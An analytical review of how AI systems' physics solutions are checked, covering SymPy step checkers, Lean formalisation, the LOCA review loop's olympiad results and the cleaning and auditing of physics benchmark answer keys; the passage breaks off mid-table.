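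SymPy checks whether a step follows from its principle but doesn't check the principle itself. The same method would therefore pass the solution that ignored friction, because v² = 2gL sin θ does follow from K = mgL sin θ and K = ½mv². It would also pass the 4.0 m/s solution if the solver had boxed K = mv² as the principle.

Algebra software is most useful when a solution stays symbolic until the end. Dan, Cai and Wang (2025) found in *Symbolic or Numerical?* that models trained for long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, tended to derive a formula before inserting numbers. Chat-oriented models more often inserted the numbers immediately, which leaves little to check except arithmetic.

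### A step-by-step algebra checker

Gao, Li and colleagues automated this kind of check in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025). They tested it on the 36 graduate-level and research-level problems in TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems.

A model first writes 50 solutions to a problem. The system turns each final formula into a Python function, evaluates it at five sets of inputs, and keeps one solution from each group that gives the same outputs. An AI agent then goes through each remaining solution step by step. It writes and runs a SymPy script for each calculation where it can, compares the output with the solution, and judges the whole solution right or wrong. The agent repeats this check ten times, and the system selects the solution with the most favourable verdicts. When several solutions score equally well, the model compares them in pairs.

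The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the solutions and also judged them. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model judges whole solutions, without SymPy | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Step-by-step agent with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| At least one of the 50 is right | 85.7% | 63.6% |

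The seemingly large jump at Level 5 is a difference of two problems. The SymPy agent solved six, and taking the most common answer solved four. At Level 4, the agent solved one fewer than the most common answer did. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent solved 18 of the 36 problems, against 14 for the most common answer, and with OpenAI's o4-mini-high it solved 14 of 25, against 13. The agent probably helps, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

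It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the algebra software. Gao and colleagues attribute it partly to the scripts and partly to having a model revisit each step, but they didn't test a step-by-step agent without SymPy. The agent ran a script for 83% of the steps it checked. In a cosmology problem, it found that a solution had got the average of a truncated bell curve wrong by a factor of σ, the curve's width. A check of units would have missed this error because σ has no units in that problem.

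SymPy handled ordinary algebra, derivatives and integrals well, but could only partly check approximations and limits. It could not check general tensor calculations in relativity or advanced path integrals, a standard tool of quantum field theory. The agent sometimes penalised correct steps because it could not verify them. The difficulty of checking approximations is a serious gap for physics, since LOCA's holistic reviewer wrongly passed an approximation in the plasma problem.

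### Physics problems in Lean

Lean needs a fuller translation, in which someone defines every object, writes every assumption as a hypothesis, and states the conclusion as a theorem. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a language model can try many approaches and Lean will reject the ones that fail. Physical laws usually enter as hypotheses or definitions, because they rest on experiment rather than on a proof Lean could check.

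*Lean4Physics* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 200 such theorems, 104 from university textbooks and 96 from competition problems. Experts wrote and checked the formal statements, and the models had to supply the proofs. Its library, PhysLib, builds in the seven base units, so lengths, times and masses are different types of object. It also contains theorems, mostly about mechanics.

The statements already contain much of the physics. One textbook task gives a position of 3t² − 2t, in metres and seconds, and asks for a proof that the acceleration is 6 m/s² and the initial velocity −2 m/s. Its hypotheses include the law for constant acceleration, x = ½at² + v₀t, so the model only has to match coefficients. A competition task about an object circling inside a rough bowl supplies Newton's second law in the horizontal and vertical directions. It also supplies formulas for the friction and the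 normal force, although both follow from those two equations.

Each model had 16 attempts at each proof. With the library in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 40.5% of the theorems and Claude Sonnet 4 proved 35.0%. Three smaller models trained specifically to write Lean proofs in mathematics proved 13% to 16%. No model proved more than 12% of the 34 hardest competition theorems.

Without the library in the prompt, Gemini's score fell to 8.5% and Claude's to 2.5%. This is evidence that the library is effective, as *Lean4Physics* claims, but the comparison slightly overstates how effective, because a model without the library has to prove theorems about terms whose definitions it can't see.

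Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026, Krippendorf and colleagues judged the latest general-purpose models very good at proving statements that someone else has formalised, less reliable at choosing definitions, and clearly weak at organising a large library. One reason is that Lean gives immediate feedback on a proof, but no program can check whether a definition captures the intended physics.

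In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to help formalise a standard textbook on quantum computing. They extracted 687 numbered items, such as theorems and exercises, and formalised 505. The rest included intuitive arguments, numerical calculations and essay questions. The resulting benchmark has 1,019 theorems, and the researchers have a complete proof of each. They have not published scores for individual models, so it is still hard to quantify how well current models do at formal physics.

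### The Higgs theorem that failed

The largest physics library in Lean is Physlib, a community project known until recently as PhysLean. It is separate from the PhysLib in Lean4Physics. Its contributors start from assumptions that a physicist might choose for a particular calculation and prove what follows, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms.

In 2026, this work exposed an error in a widely cited paper from 2006, as Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, describes. The paper concerns an extension of particle physics' Standard Model with two Higgs fields instead of one. The model is stable only if the fields' potential energy V has a floor, a value that it never goes below. One can write V as

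V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k)

where K₀ measures the overall size of the fields and the vector k, whose length is at most 1, describes how they relate to each other. The 2006 paper took the model to be stable if, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

That condition ensures that V has a lower bound for each k separately, but stability requires a single lower bound that holds for every k. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only at k = (1, 0, 0), where J₂ is also zero, so the condition holds. But wherever J₂ is negative, the lowest value of V for that k is −J₂²/(4J₄). If k turns 0.1 radians away from (1, 0, 0) towards negative k₂, this is about −100. At 0.01 radians it is about −10,000, and it keeps falling without limit as the angle shrinks, so V has no overall lower bound.

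The mistake was a logical one, inferring "one floor works for every k" from "every k has a floor". Checking the units and algebra of the individual formulas would not have found it.

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first substantial error that formalisation has found in a physics paper. The error affects only models on the boundary between stable and unstable, and he expects it to have little effect on later results. He did the work without extensive use of AI. The case is worrying because he chose the paper expecting it to be correct and easy to formalise, and it was among the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalise. One paper is not enough to estimate an error rate.

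### What a proof leaves open

A similar logical slip can go unnoticed in the theorem's statement. Yin and colleagues found one in an earlier benchmark on quantum algorithms. The task was meant to show that an error f(m) shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, which requires one constant K such that f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. The formal statement let K depend on m, so choosing K = m·f(m) makes it true for any f. Lean accepts the proof because the statement is true as written.

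A definition can also contain the whole answer. Suppose the task is to show that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels ½at² in time t. Yin and colleagues show that one can define the distance travelled as ½at² and then prove that it equals ½at². Lean accepts this as well. A faithful version would define a position x(t) with second derivative a and zero initial position and velocity, then derive the formula from that.

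Real translations have the same problem. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) formalised 200 university-level physics problems and solutions with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and one human expert. Every formalisation compiled. But in one problem about the potential energy of an electric charge, the informal solution evaluated an integral along a path from infinity, while the Lean proof proved little more than x − 0 = x. In more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs, the translation replaced physical objects with simpler ones, such as a quantum state with a single complex number. Meadows and colleagues blame this partly on Lean's mathematical library, which lacked direct support for the notation of quantum mechanics and for vector calculus.

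More usefully, about a quarter of the formalisations included premises that the informal solution had left out, such as a condition to rule out division by zero.

Lean can check whether a physical law applies if somebody has formalised both the law's conditions and the relevant facts about the problem. In the block problem, if the translator leaves out friction, Lean will accept a proof that the block reaches 7.0 m/s, because a frictionless block would. But if the formal problem includes the friction coefficient of 0.20, and the theorem on conservation of mechanical energy has the hypothesis that friction does no work, the solver can't prove that hypothesis and so can't use the theorem.

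Krippendorf and colleagues suggest treating approximations this way, with explicit limits on where each one holds. The plasma step would have needed the hypothesis that the frequency was far below the 15 MHz at which the ions circle, and the problem's 1 GHz contradicts that. But a person or a model still has to choose the right condition and copy the right frequency from the problem. For a real experiment, somebody also has to measure whether the apparatus behaves as the hypotheses describe.

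Machine checking therefore covers derivations much better than the choice of principles, but it can still make the principles easier to review. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system for translating research papers into Lean, lists each hypothesis of a formal theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks any hypothesis that the paper does not state. The translated paper's author can then check each assumption without reading the Lean proofs, which in one example were part of about 26,000 lines of code.

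## Whether the structure makes answers more often correct

The olympiad version of LOCA uses no algebra software or theorem prover, so any gain in accuracy must come from language models rewriting and reviewing text. Most of the evidence for such a gain comes from one exam, the theory paper of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad.

### Seven problems, 320 points

The exam had six problems worth 45 points each and one worth 50. Jian and colleagues wrote a step-by-step marking scheme with guidance from the committee that set the problems, and used it to grade every method they compared. The problems were new, so their solutions are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

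Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 313 with LOCA and 282 with direct prompting, in which it answers in a single pass. The best human score was 204, though Li's slides give 207. All four models that Jian and colleagues tried beat the best human without LOCA, so the comparison with humans doesn't show whether LOCA improves accuracy.

Few-shot chain of thought, which puts worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, is a stronger baseline and scored 302. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model explores and compares several partial solutions, scored 300. A plain request to think step by step scored 295, a debate between two copies of the model scored 292, and Self-Refine scored 288. Graph of Thoughts, a more elaborate method related to Tree of Thoughts, scored 258, less than direct prompting.

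The table gives the marks for each problem. It includes Physics Supernova, a rival system, and three versions of LOCA with one component replaced.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45 | 41 | 45 | 33 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 282 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 45 | 45 | 45 | 41 | 45 | 42 | 39 | 302 |
| Physics Supernova | 45 | 32 | 39 | 43 | 45 | 43 | 45 | 292 |
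| LOCA without structured augmentation | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 39 | 308 |
| LOCA without structured review | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 39 | 44 | 39 | 302 |
| LOCA with holistic review | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 39 | 44 | 39 | 302 |
| LOCA | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 45 | 313 |

No problem was too hard for the simpler methods. Adding up the best baseline score on each problem gives 314, one point more than LOCA's total, although nobody could have picked out those solutions without the marking scheme. LOCA was better at avoiding mistakes on nearly all the problems at once.

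LOCA also raised the scores of the three other models, by 11 points for GPT-5, 35 for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 and 48 for OpenAI's o3. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, the developers added a test on the International Physics Olympiad, where the score was 28.6 out of 30 with LOCA and 26.4 without it. They replaced the exam's figures with text, which removed a real difficulty. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) classifies two of the three problems in the 2025 exam as requiring measurements from figures.

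### Two problems decide the ablations

Without structured augmentation, the model still revised its solution in response to the reviewers' comments, but with a generic prompt, and the score fell by 5 points. Simplifying the reviewers' prompt to remove its structured requirements lowered the score by 11 points, as did replacing step-by-step review with holistic review.

On these figures, the review matters more than the format. LOCA kept 26 points of its 31-point gain over direct prompting with a generic rewriting prompt. The version with holistic review is essentially the original design by Fang and colleagues, and it only matches few-shot prompting despite its rewriting and repeated review.

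The drops in total score come from only one or two problems, so they are less systematic than the totals suggest. The two versions with 11-point drops each lost six points on problem 5 and six on problem 7, while the version with the 5-point drop lost six on problem 7 alone. All three reduced versions scored one point higher than full LOCA on problem 6, the asteroid problem.

In Problem 7, the plasma problem, the holistic reviewer passed the step that neglected the ions' inertia, so step-by-step review could plausibly help there. Problem 5 is harder to explain, because Jian and colleagues rate its reasoning as easy and its calculations as basic, and six of their eight baselines got full marks on it, including the one that simply asked the model to think step by step. The reduced versions might well have solved it on a second run.

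The three losses also shouldn't be added together as if each component contributed its own share. Jian and colleagues replaced one component at a time, and the two changes to the review lost the same marks on the same problems. Both features may be needed to catch those errors, but both losses could also be due to chance.

### Luck, computation and marking

Jian and colleagues report one score for each method, apparently from a single run. Such scores can vary between runs. Qiu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad and had human experts mark the solutions. The model averaged 21.4 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

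Scaled to a 320-point exam, that is about 12 points. If the runs are independent, the difference between two single runs varies √2 times as much as either score, or about 17 points. The variation on the Chinese exam is probably smaller, because seven problems average out luck better than three and a score near the maximum has little room to rise. Still, an 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 31-point gain over direct prompting is less likely to be, especially since all four models improved.

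Unequal computation is a bigger obstacle to interpreting the gain. LOCA sends every step to two reviewers in every round. If it requires three passes in a row, as the cleaning version does, a 25-step solution needs at least 150 judgements, plus the draft and the rewriting. Direct prompting needs one request, and the debate, with two copies of the model and three rounds, needs only a few. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they prioritized performance over saving computation, but they did not give any baseline a comparable amount of computation.

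Extra computation can raise scores without any structure. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports five trials on each of the six problems in the 2022 Chinese exam. Single answers were right in 16 of the 30 trials, and a vote among several answers was right in 18. A method that also had a language model judge the answers over several turns got 19, or 21 with a human judge instead. Every method failed one problem in all five trials, so extra computation doesn't always help. But more attempts alone might produce a fair share of LOCA's gain.

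The developers marked their own system's solutions, and they do not mention hiding which method produced each one. Marking and setup can change scores a lot. *SciAgent* (2025) reports 264 points on the same exam for a team of AI agents also based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18 points below what Jian and colleagues got by prompting the model directly. SciAgent's agents included a reviewer, so either the agents made the model worse or the two teams tested and marked differently. The 18-point gap is larger than any difference in LOCA's ablations.

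### Rivals with ordinary solutions

Other systems review and revise solutions without splitting them into principles and derivations. Physics Supernova gives Gemini 2.5 Pro one tool that reads figures and another that reviews the work, classifies the likely type of error and identifies the faulty expression. The model decides when to use them. Over five runs on the international exam, the system averaged 23.5 out of 30 points, compared with 21.4 for the model alone. Without the reviewing tool, the system averaged 22.4, so the tool added about one point.

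*P1-VL* (2026) describes PhysicsMinions as dividing the work among groups of AI agents that read the figures, solve the problem and review the solution. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) collects PhysicsMinions' results with several models, including P1, an open-weight model trained for physics, and P1-VL, a version of P1 that can process figures.

In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started from a small version of P1. They trained it on 338,000 examples, including mathematical solutions and checks and repairs of such solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. The resulting model, SU-01, averaged 20.3 points on the 2025 international exam, up from the starting model's 17.7 and just above the gold-medal line of 19.7. They then added a whole-solution review loop like Huang and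 Yang's.

| System on the 2025 international exam | Model alone | With the system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics Supernova | 21.4 | 23.5 | 2.1 |
| PhysicsMinions with P1 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 2.0 |
| PhysicsMinions with P1-VL | 21.0 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| SU-01 with its review loop | 20.3 | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| LOCA, figures replaced by text | 26.4 | 28.6 | 2.2 |

LOCA's gain is about the same as that of Physics Supernova or of PhysicsMinions with P1. LOCA started closer to full marks, which arguably made its task harder, and it recovered 61% of the missing points, whereas Physics Supernova recovered 24%. But the other systems lost some points on figures that LOCA did not have to read. The marking also differed, because a language model marked the PhysicsMinions solutions and gave full credit for any correct final answer, whatever the reasoning.

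SU-01's loop helped much more in mathematics. It raised the model's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from 21 to 35 out of 42, and on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad from 15 to 35. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since human experts assigned the higher scores and an automatic grader the lower ones. A likely reason for the smaller gain in physics is that P1, as Huang points out, works only with text, so when it has to guess what a figure shows, it can't correct the guess by rereading its own algebra.

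### What a fair test would need

A test of the structure itself would have to give each method the same amount of computation. One group of solutions could go through LOCA, a second through a loop with the same number of requests but ordinary prose and an ordinary reviewer, and a third could come from a vote among independent attempts. If LOCA still gave more correct answers, the next test would compare reviewing the same steps with and without the principle and derivation labels. Jian and colleagues' ablations come close to this second test, but they cover only one run on one exam.

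The test would need several exams and several runs of each. It would also need problems that are new to the models, which is hard to ensure once an exam is public. As one remedy, *PHYRD* proposes to keep adding dated problems from newly published research. All methods should get the figures in the same form.

Markers should not know which method wrote a solution, and they should mark the argument as well as the answer. Someone also has to check the exam itself for errors. Huang found that one figure in the 2025 international exam showed light shifted towards higher frequencies, although the geometry in another figure implied a shift towards lower ones. The official solutions also contained an error in a formula. When scores are within a few points of the maximum, errors like these can determine which method scores higher.

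The test should also count the correct drafts that each loop turned into wrong answers. The final score reflects only the net change, so a method that fixes ten solutions and breaks nine scores the same as one that fixes one and breaks none.

### When the model is seldom wrong

Suppose a model solves a share a of its problems. A review loop repairs a share r of the wrong solutions and spoils a share d of the right ones. The new share of correct solutions is

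a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

The loop helps only if it repairs more wrong solutions than it spoils right ones. This means (1 − a)r must be greater than ad, where a is the share of solutions that are right at first, r is the share of wrong solutions the loop repairs, and d is the share of right solutions it spoils. If the loop repairs half of all wrong solutions, it helps a model that is right 88% of the time (about the share of marks Gemini 2.5 Pro got by direct prompting) as long as it spoils fewer than 6.8% of the right solutions. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the limit is about 1%.

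Better models are also better reviewers, so d should fall as a rises. But r may fall too, because the remaining errors are the hardest for the model to detect. The asteroid formula that lost its minus sign was already wrong before the revision, so it doesn't count towards d, but it shows that a repair can introduce a new error.

GPT-6 Astra scored that 98% by getting 49 of Chandra and colleagues' 50 research calculations right, using Codex, OpenAI's ordinary tool for programmers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right. Without web search, both models got 46. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems mean little.

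LOCA would have had few remaining errors to correct. Astra's one failure was on a problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that produces it. No model solved it, and the answer depends on interpreting the question's terms loosely, which a strict reviewer would be more likely to forbid than to suggest. Opus failed on that problem and three others. In one, it used the starting conditions from a published paper instead of those in the question, and in another it drew a false conclusion about how fast a series converges. A careful reviewer might have caught both errors. In the third, Opus kept hitting its output limit and gave no valid answer, so there was no draft to review.

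Even if LOCA helped such a model, the benefit would be hard to prove. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, by the usual statistical standard, requires about 2,300 problems for each method. Detecting a fall from 12% to 6% requires about 350.

Huang's results suggest that a strong model still benefits from reviewing its solutions, and that a simple review can be enough. He had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two or four solutions to each part of the 2025 international exam, then merge them in pairs, correcting any errors it found. A separate component took measurements from the figures. By Huang's own marking, the system got full marks in all five runs.

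One part asked for the force on a mass that moves away from the centre, and 5 of the 20 solutions had the wrong sign, so that the force pulled the mass back. Huang suspects that the model had seen too many problems about springs, which do pull a mass back. Whenever the model compared a solution with the right sign to one with the wrong sign, it chose correctly. If a quarter of solutions are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that four solutions are all wrong is 1 in 256. LOCA's reviewers, who saw only one version, had missed the same kind of mistake in the asteroid problem.

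The perfect score may overstate the system's ability. Google released the model seven months after the exam, so the solutions may have been in its training data. Huang also chose the combination of methods that worked on this exam, and he did not deduct points when a solution left out limiting cases that the official scheme rewards but the question does not request. Still, he argues persuasively that a system can't make up for a model's misunderstanding of the physics, and that a stronger model can work with a simpler system.

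A newer result avoids the problem of leaked solutions. In July 2026, Huawei's assistant Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory exam of that year's International Physics Olympiad under the official marking standard, according to *Huawei's Celia Scores Well Above the Theory Gold Line at IPhO 2026*, an article on the Chinese news site Qianlong (2026). The article relies on Huawei's account and attributes the score partly to step-by-step self-checking and symbolic calculation. It gives no score for the underlying model without them, so the benefit of the checking is unknown.

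Weaker models have more to gain. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of Chandra and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27, and GLM 5.3 solved 21. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, and step-by-step review should catch this kind of mistake. The models in LOCA's test fit this pattern loosely. o3 gained the most, and it must have lost at least 48 points without LOCA, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

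But a user who wants correct answers can also switch to a better model. Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem and DeepSeek $0.75, so a loop that raised DeepSeek's cost more than about threefold would make DeepSeek more expensive than Astra. LOCA's many reviews would probably raise the cost by more than that. Chandra and colleagues leave open whether specialised systems would improve on the ordinary tools they used.

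## Cleaning solution collections and training on structured steps

The cleaning version of LOCA is meant for answers that developers will reuse in thousands of tests and training runs, where a mistake does lasting damage. A review loop makes more sense for these answers than for a single question, where it is a poor choice because switching to a better model costs less.

### Two conditions for keeping an answer

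The cleaning version takes a question with an existing worked answer and rewrites the solution. It keeps the pair only if the rewritten solution passes the review loop and its result matches the original answer.

Neither condition is enough by itself. In the problem about the two metal cylinders, the augmenting model repaired the solution and reached a different answer from the draft. The repaired version could well pass review, but only comparing the two answers reveals that the original was wrong. Matching answers without review is also risky, because a model that solves the problem from scratch can make the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key. Fang and colleagues call this false agreement.

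When the two answers differ, the method rejects the pair without determining which answer is right. An expert can then work from the rewritten solution.

### Three samples of 100

Fang and colleagues tried this on 100 questions from each of three collections. PHYBench has competition problems with human-written solutions, and PHYSICS has problems from PhD qualifying exams. ABench-Physics, a mix of university and competition problems, gives only final answers, so the researchers had GPT-5 write the solutions. Human experts found 20, 22 and 13 wrong answers in the three samples, respectively.

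The table shows the results when LOCA used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The residual error rate is the share of wrong answers among those the method kept.

| Collection | Wrong answers kept | Right answers discarded | Residual error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 1 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 1.69% (1 of 59) | 0.04% to 9.1% |
| PHYSICS | 1 of 22 | 18 of 78 | 1.64% (1 of 61) | 0.04% to 8.8% |
| ABench-Physics | 1 of 13 | 6 of 87 | 1.22% (1 of 82) | 0.03% to 6.6% |

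Each error rate is based on only one error, so the intervals are wide and no single sample is enough to show that the true rate is below 2%. Together, the samples have 3 errors in 202 kept answers, or 1.5%, with an interval from 0.3% to 4.3%. That is still far below the 18% of sampled answers that were wrong before cleaning.

The residual rate also depends on how dirty the collection was. If e is the share of wrong answers at the start, m the share of wrong answers that slip through, and k the share of right answers kept, the residual rate is

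em / (em + (1 − e)k)

On PHYBench, e was 0.20, m was 0.05 and k was 0.725. With the same m and k, a collection that started with half its answers wrong would end up with 6.5% wrong, and one that started with 5% wrong would end up with 0.4%. A developer who quotes 1.69% for another collection assumes that the collection resembles PHYBench.

The filter discards more than a quarter of the right answers, and probably not at random, since a model is more likely to flag a solution that is hard for it to follow. Every model that Fang and colleagues tested scored highest on the 59 PHYBench questions that remained after filtering, perhaps partly because the filter removed harder ones. The filtered set is therefore questionable as a test, and it may also be less useful for training than its low error rate suggests.

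### Simpler filters and missing parts

Fang and colleagues compared LOCA with nine other filters. Most solve the problem again and keep the original answer if the two results agree. One has a model review the original solution and keeps the answer after three favourable verdicts in a row. Self-Refine combines both ideas. They also tested LOCA with an ordinary rewriting prompt, with an ordinary reviewer, and with both. The table shows the total results for selected methods over all 300 questions.

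| Method, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong answers kept (of 55) | Right answers kept (of 245) | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviews of the original | 28 | 226 | 11.0% |
| Self-Refine | 23 | 218 | 9.5% |
| Direct prompting | 17 | 172 | 9.0% |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 17 | 171 | 9.0% |
| Debate | 15 | 172 | 8.0% |
| Graph of Thoughts | 12 | 164 | 6.8% |
| LOCA, ordinary rewriting | 15 | 200 | 7.0% |
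| LOCA, ordinary reviewer | 14 | 211 | 6.2% |
| LOCA, both ordinary | 13 | 208 | 5.9% |
| LOCA | 3 | 199 | 1.5% |

LOCA did best on all three samples, with 3 errors in total against at least 12 for the other methods, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Its lead on a single sample could be luck. On PHYBench, for example, LOCA let through one wrong answer and direct prompting let through three.

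With ordinary rewriting, LOCA kept 200 right answers, against 199 with the full method, but it kept five times as many wrong ones. Being stricter therefore doesn't explain the result. This is better evidence for the structure than anything from the olympiad, where the ablation results depended on one or two problems.

Oddly, replacing one component hurt results about as much as replacing both. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two depend on each other. This is plausible, because a reviewer can't easily check principles that the solution doesn't state, and stating them helps less if nobody checks them separately. The three reduced versions performed too similarly to rank.

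The structure doesn't explain the whole gap between LOCA and Self-Refine, though. With ordinary versions of both parts, LOCA has no special structure, yet it let through 13 wrong answers compared with Self-Refine's 23. The stopping rule may explain some of that difference. The methods also used unequal amounts of computation, and Fang and colleagues did not test a combination that needs little computation, such as solving the problem again and reviewing the original solution.

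LOCA's results depend heavily on the model. On PHYBench with DeepSeek-R1, LOCA kept 39 answers, of which 4 were wrong, a residual rate of 10.3%. Few-shot prompting with the same model kept 35, of which 2 were wrong, a rate of 5.7%. Five of the other filters also had lower rates than LOCA. With GPT-5, LOCA's rate was 6.6%, only slightly lower than debate's 7.0%. The researchers used Gemini for the other two samples because it had done best on PHYBench, so its PHYBench rate may be too favorable. The other two samples are a fairer test, and Gemini did equally well on them.

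A more serious problem is that the experts used LOCA's rewritten solutions to compile the list of wrong answers. This made errors that LOCA exposed easy to see, but the experts might have missed errors that its rewriting obscured. If they missed just two wrong answers among the 59 answers that LOCA kept on PHYBench, the true residual error rate there is 5.1%. The other filters were scored against the same list, although the experts did not use those filters' output to compile it.

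### The same questions, audited without LOCA

The September 2026 audit by Ansari and colleagues covered the same 100 PHYBench questions. From PHYBench and three other collections, they gathered 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Physics PhD students then looked for the reason for each failure. They first checked whether the question or the reference solution was faulty. If neither was, they decided whether the model's answer or the grading was wrong.

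For the remaining two collections, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists examined the questions regardless of whether the model had failed on them. They wrote down their own approach before reading any reference solution, and they repaired faulty questions where they could.

| Collection | Faulty question or reference | Faulty grading | Model wrong | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before and after |
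|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

One faulty reference answer was for a question about the angles between stars as seen from two moving frames. The question asked for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two pairs of stars, and the reference answer was −√2. The ratio can't be negative, because 1 − cos θ never is. The reference solution had the right algebraic expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

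Many judgements were harder than that. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and gave the same label to 71% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grading. The pairs agreed 89% of the time on whether the model was at fault. The reviewers weren't fully independent of AI, because each also saw a preliminary review written by an AI model.

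Scores rose for different reasons in different collections. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, they rose mainly because grading improved. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol got about 96 of 202 questions right before the audit and about 91 of 116 afterwards. It gained no right answers, and its percentage rose because the experts removed 86 questions it had been failing. If they wrongly removed some hard but sound questions, the new score is too high. The choice of questions to audit also favours the model, because nobody checked the questions it had passed in those four collections.

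The auditors found 13 faulty questions in PHYBench, while Fang and colleagues counted 20 wrong answers in the same set. The auditors didn't compare their list with Fang's, but the two counts are compatible, since the auditors checked only the 56 questions that the model had failed and 13 is therefore a minimum. Their work, done without LOCA's output, confirms that a large share of the answers are faulty, but not that LOCA let only one faulty answer through.

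The audit also suggests that Fang and colleagues underestimated a limitation of their method. They say that a small fraction of questions may be ambiguous or wrong, and that LOCA checks only answers. Specialists who checked questions regardless of the model's score found that 30 of 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 in CritPt were faulty, often because an assumption was missing. One CritPt question gave a coupling strength of 1 for a magnet without specifying which of two common conventions it followed, and the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model rewriting the solution would probably use the convention that gives the reference answer, and the faulty question would then pass.

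Correcting the answer key also doesn't fix grading errors. Fang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.0% on 100 original PHYBench questions and 50.3% on the same questions with corrected answers. They note that the corrected score is closer to the 61.9% reported for people, but the human score would probably rise with a corrected key as well. In the audit, bad grading caused three times as many of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent PHYBench failures as bad questions and reference answers did. If the 50.3% came from the same grading program, it may still be far too low. The much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% before the audit and 89.9% after it.

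### Does the format train better models?

Faulty answers should matter even more in training, where a model learns to reproduce them. Fang and colleagues measured how cleaning changes test scores but did not train a model on cleaned solutions, so the evidence on training has to come from other work.

A model trained on structured solutions might improve for at least three reasons. The format might teach it to reason better, the solutions might contain fewer mistakes or come from a better source, or the steps might allow more detailed feedback. Training two copies of a model on the same solutions, written as ordinary prose for one copy and as principles and derivations for the other, would isolate the effect of the format.

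*Reason, Reward, Refine* comes close to this with four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each of its 2,494 training solutions has seven labelled parts, including the principle, the governing equation, the substitution and the calculation. The table gives average scores on five sets of physics questions.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Prompt with formulas looked up | Trained on structured solutions | Step reward and feedback added |
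|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 32.5% | 41.1% | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 64.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.5% | 54.3% | 51.0% | 61.5% |

Training on the structured solutions alone improved two models and made two worse, leaving the mean at about 43%. Simply giving the models relevant formulas raised it to 50%. No group was trained on the same solutions in prose, so the format might have helped a little while the training did harm in some other way. However, RLAWM's two-block format by itself also didn't help larger models.

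In *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on a larger scale. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn the derivations in theoretical physics papers into problems, solve them, and list the key steps of each solution. This gave them 80,000 training problems. One training set paired each problem with R1's original chain of thought, typically about 10,000 tokens long. Another used solutions of about 1,100 tokens that R1 wrote from the key steps. A third contained only the half of the original chains that scored best against the key steps.

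| Training set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own reasoning (80,000) | 38.0% | 36.3% | 44.3% |
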